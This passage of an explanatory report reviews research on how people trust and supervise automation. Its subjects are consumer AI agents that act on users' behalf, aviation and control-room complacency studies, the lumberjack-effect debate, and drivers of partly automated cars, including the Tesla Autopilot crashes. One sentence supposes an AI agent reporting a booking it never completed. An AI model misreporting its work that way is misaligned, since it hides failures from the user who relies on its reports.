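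The shoppers completed these purchases themselves and weren't asked to trust an agent with the decision, so the original shortfall in purchases doesn't show that people take advice but refuse action. Forrester notes that when Walmart put its own shopping assistant inside ChatGPT, people who used it reportedly bought at about 70% of the rate of those on Walmart's website. This comparison uses a different baseline from the earlier one, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, some of the original shortfall probably came from a checkout that people found awkward or unfamiliar.

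### Twenty students and one email

Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students use an agent, OpenClaw, and rate it after each task, whereas survey respondents usually only imagine using one. Their small study is the closest thing to a direct comparison of advice and action within the same people. The students all did the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account. They asked OpenClaw to find a tuition deadline in a folder of files, write and send an email to a professor, recommend one of three internships, plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

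The table shows their average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. "Wish for approval" is how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

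The students wanted to approve the email far more than any other task, which was the largest effect in the study. They also trusted the agent less with the email, though the difference was clear for only three of the other four tasks. High stakes alone can't explain this. The researchers designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes, because a student could submit the wrong file, yet students wanted approval least for that task. The agent only named the file, and the student could look at it before submitting, whereas the email had already been sent.

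All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which a user regrets handing over a task because the agent acted without her authorisation, even though she thinks the result was good. They distinguish it from the loss of trust that follows a mistake, and from *automation surprise*, which occurs when, for example, a pilot can't work out what the autopilot is doing or why.

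One student participant had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. The agent did what the student had authorised, so it didn't overreach. It seems that people can ask for an outcome and still expect to be consulted at the last step, just as someone who tells a colleague to "get that letter out today" may expect to see it first.

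The schedule task suggests that people can want to be told about an action without wanting to approve it first. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it. But the average desire for approval on that task was only 2.55, so most of them would probably have been satisfied with being told.

The study's main difficulty is that the email was also the task the agent did worst, with a success rating of 3.70 when every other task scored at least 4.30. A student who found the email mediocre had good reason to trust the agent less and to wish she had seen a draft, whatever she thought about permission. Pochampally and colleagues reply that most participants considered the content adequate or good, but a student still has reason to want another look at a merely adequate email to her professor. Showing only some students a preview of the same email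 would help separate the effect of quality from that of permission.

The email task also differed from the others in that it reached another person, it had a social side and the agent could not undo it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences mattered. Because there was only one email task, the result could also depend on something particular to writing to professors. The tasks came in a fixed order, so some students may just have been startled the first time the agent did something irreversible.

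The version of OpenClaw the students used sends email without showing it to the user first, so they were reacting partly to one product's design. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be at least as cautious, because their participants were computer science students comfortable with AI. But 15 of the 20 students listed security and unintended actions among their concerns before they began, and people who know less about software may worry less about what it could do and so be less cautious.

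### Trusting a plan that looks right

People who are wary of agents in general may still trust a particular plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money moved. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

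The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed. The table covers the 63 people who could not intervene. The middle column is calculated from the researchers' measure of calibrated trust, which counts a person as right if they trust a correct plan or distrust a flawed one.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
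| Exchange currency, in two transactions | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always carried out only one of them. Beforehand, 89% of people had expected the plan to work, and about half still trusted the outcome after the agent had finished. In the Japan task the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request.

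Some of this trust was more reasonable than the researchers' scoring implies. They counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, but the agent paid the bill correctly 78% of the time. Trust in the currency and Japan cases is harder to justify.

Involving people in the work did not make their trust more accurate. Those who could edit plans improved the currency plan a little but made all three correct plans slightly worse. People who took part in both stages also found the work more demanding. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and today's agents would probably avoid many of its mistakes. People would then see flawed plans less often, but this would have less effect on whether they recognise them.

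These participants were far more trusting than the people in most of the surveys, partly because He and colleagues asked them whether a plan would work, not whether they would let an agent exchange their own savings. Participants stood to lose only a bonus of a few pence.

### What carries over from one task to the next

General-purpose agents give advice and take actions in the same chat window, so a person's experience with one could shape what she expects of the other. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people's expectations of an AI carry over from one task to another. They had 240 Americans correct grammar, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten items of each. On every item, participants either answered themselves or let an AI answer, then saw the right answer and estimated how likely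 the AI was to get the next one right. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

Participants' ratings of the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. If one person finished the grammar task expecting 40% accuracy and another expected 80%, their expectations for trip planning would differ by about 12 points before they saw the AI plan anything.

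Beliefs also moved slowly within each task. The researchers compared each change with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, would recommend:

recommended change = (result − current belief) ÷ (weight of prior belief + number of results seen)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight reflects how firmly someone held her starting belief, which the researchers inferred from how much she expected one right or wrong answer to change her mind. Suppose she expects the AI to be right 60% of the time, and that belief has a weight of nine. If the AI's first answer is correct, she should raise her estimate by (1 − 0.6) ÷ (9 + 1), or 4 percentage points. On average, participants changed their estimates by about half the amount given by the formula.

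Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since careless grammar is some evidence about how carefully a system was built. The danger is that people generalise too far. A user who has had months of good film suggestions and well-written emails from an assistant may expect it to book flights just as well before she has seen it book one.

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, "delegation" meant letting the AI answer a quiz question and accepting its answer. The AI didn't send or buy anything, so the experiment shows that belief in a system's competence carries over but leaves open whether permission to act does too.

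Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust in an assistant's advice does not extend to trust in its actions. The students in their study watched the agent find a tuition deadline and rated that task a near-perfect success. In the email task that came straight after, they still wanted the agent to ask before sending. By the end, 14 of the 20 students considered OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 considered it riskier, so at least 12 held both opinions.

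People can sensibly take an assistant's advice but refuse to let it act, even if they think it is equally competent at both. Suppose the traveller from Manchester believes an agent picks the right flight 95 times in 100. If it only makes suggestions, she will catch some of the five mistakes while she books. If it buys the tickets without asking, she pays for all five wrong flights. Other reasons for refusing have little to do with competence. People told Forrester that they feared losing control and having their data exposed, and that they were unsure who would be liable for a mistake. Wright and colleagues found that some shoppers keep a choice for themselves because they enjoy the search.

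People may still become more willing to let an assistant act as they see it perform well over a longer period. In a June 2026 YouGov poll, 52% of Americans who used AI at least daily said they would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. In the April poll, 34% of people who got recipes from AI refused to let it shop for them, compared with 56% of Americans overall. Familiarity could be making people more willing, but people who like AI may also use it more and delegate more to it. Neither poll followed the same people over time, so their results fit either explanation. The polls also don't measure how carefully people who say they want to approve every purchase will read an agent's approval requests once it starts sending them.

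## What have studies of automation complacency found?

To find out how closely people watch a machine that usually gets things right, researchers have mostly used simulated cockpits and control rooms.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Much of this work goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and similar industries. It pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator. That usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

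Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly by hand with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring a machine, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. He also has to take over just when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal running, and he starts without a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel.

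Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

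A more serious problem, in Bainbridge's view, is that a company installs an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the machine's calculations as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the problem is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI agent that reports a booking it never completed hides its failure from the user.

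Her paper is mainly argument, illustrated with other people's studies. It also predicts that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise. This prediction applies to today's agents.

### Measuring complacency

Aviation safety specialists used the word "complacency" before any experiment had measured its effects. One definition, given in a paper by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE (2021), is a lapse in vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such lapses make people miss failures.

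Forty people worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand to keep a target on course and managed the aircraft's fuel. They also had to make sure no engine malfunction was missed. An automatic monitor detected and dealt with malfunctions, and participants had to step in only when it missed one.

The researchers kept the monitor's reliability constant for some participants, so that it caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions throughout. For others, they switched it between those two rates every ten minutes.

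After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor had constant reliability noticed about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose monitor's reliability kept changing. The constant group included people whose monitor missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions, so good performance alone doesn't explain the difference. Constant reliability seems to have been enough to make people check less, even when that reliability was low.

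In a second experiment, participants had no steering or fuel to manage and only watched for malfunctions. They caught nearly all the malfunctions the monitor missed, however reliable the monitor was. Participants in the first experiment therefore missed malfunctions because they had other tasks, not because they couldn't spot a faulty gauge or were worn out by half an hour of watching. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which applies to displays where very little happens, because here something went wrong more than once a minute.

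Missing more of a machine's mistakes doesn't always make the overall result much worse. If a person caught 33% of the malfunctions that the better constant monitor missed, the combined total would be about 92% of all malfunctions. With the changing monitor, a person who caught 82% of what it missed would bring the total to about 95%, which is only slightly higher despite much closer watching.

### Why experience and warnings help so little

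In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed and explained complacency by where people direct their attention. Their paper, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains automation bias in much the same way.

Suppose a person is steering an aircraft by hand while a machine monitors the engines. The aircraft drifts off course within seconds if she neglects the steering, but neglecting the engine gauges usually has no effect because the machine deals with any problem. Each time she checks the gauges and finds them normal, she has taken attention away from the steering for no visible benefit. She therefore checks a little less often, her steering improves, and she has even less reason to check. This continues until the machine misses a problem, which she may also fail to notice.

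Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and report that simple practice does not overcome it. An airline pilot has more to attend to than a student at a simulator, and has seen the autopilot work on many more flights. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in experts, and in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person to watch the machine is not a reliable fix.

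Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. The attentional explanation suggests why. People probably already know that the system can fail, and reminding them doesn't free them from their other tasks. The reminder also has to outweigh the hundreds of times they have seen the system work.

People's attitudes also don't reliably predict what they will do. MITRE describes a questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed to measure a person's potential for complacency. Someone who scores high expects a lot from machines but may still watch them closely when she has nothing else to do, as the participants in the second 1993 experiment did.

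### Missed problems and bad advice

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias by having students perform a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had no automated aid, while others had a computer that also monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

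On some occasions a gauge showed a problem but the computer gave no warning. Students without the computer responded to 97% of these events, while students with it responded to 59%, even though both groups could see the same gauges. Failing to respond was an error of omission. On other occasions the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong. Students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, which was an error of commission.

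The comparison covers only the occasions when the computer failed. An aid that catches nearly everything could still leave people better off overall, as in the 1993 calculation. But the result shows that a person with an imperfect assistant can do worse than she would alone, even though she can still check for herself.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found something similar among professional pilots a year earlier. In a simulator, the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the other engine instruments showed normal readings. They said afterwards that such a warning would not be enough by itself and that they would look for other signs of fire first. Some remembered seeing signs that the simulator had never displayed. A survey of these pilots would have recorded a sensible policy for checking warnings, but not their failure to follow it in the simulator.

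### Looking without understanding

Watching a machine more closely doesn't help a person who misunderstands what it is doing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots' use of cockpit automation in the 1990s and found that it sometimes surprised even experienced crews. Modern autopilots have many *modes*, settings that change how the autopilot responds to the same instruction, and they sometimes switch modes without a command from the pilot. Pilots lost track of which mode was active, and the aircraft then did something they didn't expect. Sarter and Woods called these events *automation surprises*.

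An Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board, shows how hard it can be to separate surprise from complacency. A 1996 article that MITRE cites uses the crash as an example of pilots relying too much on automation. French investigators, however, thought the crew had probably lost track of the autopilot's mode. The pilots seem to have wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. Complacency may have played some part, because the crew could have caught the error by watching their rate of descent more closely, but they also believed the instruction they had given was correct.

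*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to argue that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how a system shows people what it is doing, both when the automation fails and when it "performs as designed" but the result is unsafe.

Consumer agents have modes too. The Manchester traveller might switch on auto-approve one evening so her agent can reorganise some files, forget about it, and ask for flight options the following week. If the agent then buys a ticket, it has followed its settings, but she might be surprised even if she has read every message it sent her.

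### Practising with failures

Experience of failure might reduce complacency even if warnings don't help much. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. When a fault occurred, a computer aid named the likely cause and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against the underlying readings before accepting it.

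During training, one group was told that the aid could make mistakes, and the other group saw it make some. The researchers then recorded which readings each person looked at and compared them with the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. This measures complacency more directly than counting missed failures, because it also identifies people who skip checks without missing a failure.

Participants generally checked less than they needed to, but those who had seen the aid fail in training checked significantly more than those who had only been told it could. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who accepted it tended to be those who had checked least, though others who had also checked too little avoided the mistake. The experiment is good evidence that seeing failures makes people check more, but it had too few participants for us to learn much from it about how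 many bad decisions the extra checking prevents.

Bainbridge had considered a related idea, keeping operators alert by making a system fail more often on purpose. She rejected it because operators would stop trusting the system. Confining the failures to training largely avoids that problem, and a wrong diagnosis in a simulator harms nobody. Consumers, who usually get no training, are more likely to see their first failure during a real purchase.

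### What happens as the machine does more

These experiments mostly compared people with and without automation, or varied how well the automation worked. Moving from suggesting to acting changes how much of the task the machine does. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey examined that change in a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies.

One review found 18 experiments that compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A task has four stages, from gathering information to carrying out the action, and the degree of automation rises when a machine takes on a later stage or does more within one stage. A system that picks a flight has a higher degree of automation than one that lists flights, and one that also pays for the flight has a higher degree still.

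The experiments rarely reported the size of their effects in a comparable form, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, counting two systems as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, it works like this:

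tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

Suppose an experiment compares three booking systems, A, B and C, ordered from least to most automated. If people cope best when A fails, next best with B and worst with C, then in all three pairs they cope worse when the more automated system fails, and tau is −1. If they cope best with B, then A, then C, this is true of every pair except A and B, and tau is −0.33.

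The table gives the averages across experiments.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on in a system and what is likely to happen next. More automation was associated with better results on ordinary days and slightly less work, but also with less situation awareness and worse results after a breakdown. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

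The results behind the averages vary considerably. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that more automation made performance worse, and three found no sign of this. For situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a slight decline and a severe one both count as −1 if they produce the same ranking.

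The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also selected or carried out an action. The average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people keep better track of a situation when they make the choices themselves. For example, a traveller who picks her flight from a list will probably remember that she leaves on Friday morning, but she may not if an AI agent picked it for her.

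Judging by the individual scores, only two of the six experiments can have contributed to the −0.90. They scored −0.82 and −1, and Manzey and Onnasch helped run both. The wider pattern has broader support, but there is little evidence for a sudden drop at this particular point.

The point also comes before assistants move from suggesting to acting. An assistant that recommends a single flight has already chosen an action, even though the user does the buying. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers who mean to support a person's decision often automate it by accident, which risks making that person a passive supervisor. By this reasoning, a traveller who buys whatever flight her assistant names has a weaker grasp of her trip than one who chooses from a list of ten, even though no agent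 is involved. The meta-analysis grouped choosing an action with carrying it out in this comparison, so it can't show how much extra harm comes from letting the assistant buy the flight too.

In these experiments, a "breakdown" meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. That is serious in a control room, but a traveller whose agent stops working can book the flight herself. An agent that keeps working but gets the date wrong is a greater danger to her. The results for situation awareness are closer to her case because they include errors of omission and commission, and the average effect in those results was weaker.

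### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and most of the tasks were simple compared with running a power station. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator. Crews carried out test procedures on pressure-relief equipment without help from a computer system and with three increasing degrees of help. In some of the tests, a valve failed to close.

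More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure, and it made no clear difference to their workload. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Elsewhere, Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so researchers can't use experiments on simpler tasks to predict how people will perform in a power station.

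The lumberjack effect's proponents replied that the experiment had not tested it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer system helping the crews did not.
- The researchers did not measure performance when everything was working, so they had nothing to compare with performance during the failure.
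- Their test of situation awareness asked which readings were important and not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- There were eight crews in each condition, possibly too few to detect a real difference.
- The crews themselves reported feeling more cut off from the process as automation increased, and the researchers gave this little weight.

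Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and still concluded that evidence for the effect in complex workplaces is lacking. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers had defined "automation failure" either too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out.

Wickens and colleagues are right about the valve. A crew with a reliable assistant should do well in an emergency, and the crews in this experiment never faced a failure of the assistant, as Skitka's students did. The result therefore provides little evidence about complacency towards the assistant. But Jamieson and Skraaning have good reason to want experiments to include a wider range of failures. Automation can work exactly as designed and still cause an accident because a sensor sends it false data. An agent fails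 in the same way when it books the wrong flight because the user's calendar has the wrong date for a wedding.

Neither side claims to have settled how far the effect extends to professionals. That uncertainty matters less for consumers, who lack a licence and years of practice and so are more like the students than the nuclear crews. However, neither group was doing consumer tasks such as booking a holiday.

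### How consumers differ from these operators

Monitoring is part of the job for pilots and control-room operators, and they may have to answer for what they miss. A consumer has no such duty, and she often hands a task to an agent so that she can stop thinking about it. Whether she is complacent or sensible to leave it unchecked depends on how much checking the task warrants.

A new user of a consumer agent also gets far less training than an operator, typically a few introductory screens. Operators rehearse emergencies in simulators, and some of what they need to know became clear only after years of use. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) drew on aviation's experience to propose minimum training for drivers of partly automated cars. They note that pilots needed to know more about how the automation worked than anyone had expected, and that working with it sometimes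 strained their attention.

In the 1993 experiment, the automated task competed for attention with two others on the same computer. A consumer using an agent has her job, her children and everything else on her phone to attend to. If the agent runs in the cloud, it may keep working after she closes the app, leaving her no display to glance at. A consumer who stops to read an approval prompt and does nothing else is more like the participants who only had to monitor, and they did very well.

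Failures are probably also rarer for a consumer. The 1993 participants had between 6 and 21 chances to notice the monitor's mistakes in each half-hour session, while her agent might go months between serious errors. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and do better on later ones, so experiments with many failures may overstate how likely she is to catch her agent's first mistake.

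The traveller has two advantages over the operators. First, she already knows when the wedding is, so she can spot the mistake by looking at the relevant date. Some industrial processes have target values that change from minute to minute, and Bainbridge notes that operators need special training or displays to know what those values should be. Second, the traveller usually has more time. Bainbridge found that people are much less effective under time pressure, and a pilot may have only seconds to respond to a fault. She may have hours or days to open the confirmation email and change the flight, depending on the airline's terms.

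## What happened when ordinary drivers had to supervise partly automated cars?

Cars provide better evidence about consumers than cockpits do. A satnav only suggests a turn, and the driver still has to make it. Over the past decade, carmakers have also sold ordinary drivers systems that steer and brake but leave the driver responsible for what the car does. Researchers have filmed drivers getting used to these systems, and US regulators have examined hundreds of the crashes that followed.

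### What the car does and what the driver must still do

*Partial driving automation* combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car behind other traffic, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. SAE International, an engineering body, ranks driving automation from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself in any conditions. Partial automation is Level 2, which still requires the driver to watch the road. At Level 3, she only has to be ready to take over.

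Volvo Cars' *Pilot Assist conditions and limitations* tells drivers using Pilot Assist, the company's partial automation, to keep track of the traffic "just like when driving unassisted". The system takes over much of the physical work, but the driver still has to watch for hazards that the car misses and brake or steer in time. She also has to notice when the steering help stops, as it can when the lane markings disappear.

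The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research organisation, showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. Its *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that most of those without training struggled to tell from the dashboard when lane centring was inactive. A short briefing on the icons helped, but many people still couldn't explain why the feature had stopped.

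### Four weeks with Pilot Assist

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist and filmed them on their ordinary trips. The longer the volunteers used the system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more distracted than when driving manually.

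*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis of the data from these drivers, found that after a month their odds of taking both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist were about 17 times higher than in manual driving, and about 10 times higher than in their first two weeks with the system. The trial's best-known figure comes from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which instead describes drivers as 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. IIHS corrected that publication after finding errors in how it had coded the video. Hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of driving time with the system. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total on the motorways and similar roads the study covered, so 6.2% is roughly four minutes.

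The 2024 analysis added 19 drivers, who drove the cars after Volvo dealers updated the software. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on distracting activities, including eating, grooming, and using a phone or the car's controls by hand.

| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
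| Ten who drove after an update to the steering | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Nine who drove after a further update to the warnings | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, both groups of ten drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. By the second fortnight, they were more distracted with it. The increase was statistically significant for the second group and just short of significant for the first. The first group also took their hands off the wheel much more over time, but the second group almost never did.

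The last nine drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, even though their cars had more urgent warnings. They differed from the others in several ways, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. The researchers had recruited people who did a lot of motorway driving and had emphasized the system's benefits instead of its limits when training them. These drivers also used Pilot Assist far more than the others, for about 26 hours in all. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that long spells on roads where the system works well may have led these drivers to relax sooner. That would fit the laboratory finding that people watch a machine less after seeing it work.

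These studies did not measure danger directly. They were too small to compare crashes, and drivers may have chosen safer moments to do other things, such as eating on an empty motorway.

### Learning to satisfy the sensor

Most of these cars try to check that the driver is paying attention. *Driver monitoring* relies on indirect signs, such as hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, because a car can't detect what someone is thinking about. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (*Finding windows of opportunity*, 2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to such checks during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot system relied on a sensor that detected slight turns of the wheel by the driver.

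If the sensor detected nothing for a while, the central screen showed a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel a little. If the driver didn't, the car began to beep. If she still didn't respond, it slowed down and locked her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts. Their behaviour changed in two directions:

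| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

By the fourth week, drivers were triggering an alert about every three miles but rarely letting one escalate. Around the alerts, they looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. After an alert ended, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner. Some stopped the alerts by nudging the wheel with a knee.

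Mueller and colleagues conclude that the reminders worked, since drivers had fewer long lapses, and also that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel before anything unpleasant happened. The data fit both conclusions. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blamed how the system trains drivers. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), he said that drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" do exactly that.

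The sensor also measured attention poorly. In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Frequent alerts of this kind may have encouraged drivers to treat them as a nuisance to clear.

Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. That driver was far less attentive than the rest, which an average would not show. The study examined behaviour only around the alerts, so it can't show how attentive people were over a whole trip. A month may also be too short for habits to settle.

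### What a name leads people to expect

Drivers form expectations about these systems before using them, partly from the systems' names. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each heard two of five real product names, without the brand or any description, and judged which activities would be safe while using the system. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". For napping, the figures were 6% for Autopilot and 3% for the others.

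These people were judging by name alone. The systems ranked in a different order among owners, who know much more about them. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) covers a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

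Super Cruise's design and advertising probably influenced owners more than its name did. Cadillac designed it for hands-free driving and advertised it with drivers clapping along to a song. If the name had been decisive, Autopilot should have come first. The owners also differed in age and sex, which may explain part of the gap. Both surveys recorded what people said was safe, not how they drove.

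### The Autopilot crashes and the recall

The largest body of evidence on failed supervision comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. It began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after cars using it hit emergency vehicles, widened the inquiry in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators excluded 489 of them for reasons such as missing data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot being off. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 13 were fatal, killing 14 people.

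In 211 of the 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to. Investigators had enough data in 109 crashes to work out when the hazard would have come into view, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. A car at 70 miles an hour covers over 150 metres in five seconds. Among 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

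Many of these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was an outlier among similar systems because it combined weak monitoring of drivers with capable driving.

Another 111 crashes resemble the automation surprises that airline pilots experienced. The driver turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted off the road at speed. Of the 55 crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the automatic steering switching off. Closer attention might have prevented some of them, but these drivers also misunderstood what the car was doing.

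Tesla's Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to steer and switched off its own steering if she persisted. Other makers' systems let her make a correction and then resumed steering. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* offers some support for this view. Owners of cars that allowed such corrections were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous.

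NHTSA's percentages cover only drivers who crashed, not those who were watching and braked in time, so they don't represent Autopilot users in general. NHTSA also couldn't establish how often cars crashed with Autopilot on, because the automatic reports Tesla received were mostly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. The investigation is strong evidence that inattention contributed to many crashes, but it can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

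On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and addressed this with a software update that strengthened the warnings. Teslarati reported that the update could also suspend the steering feature for drivers who were repeatedly inattentive.

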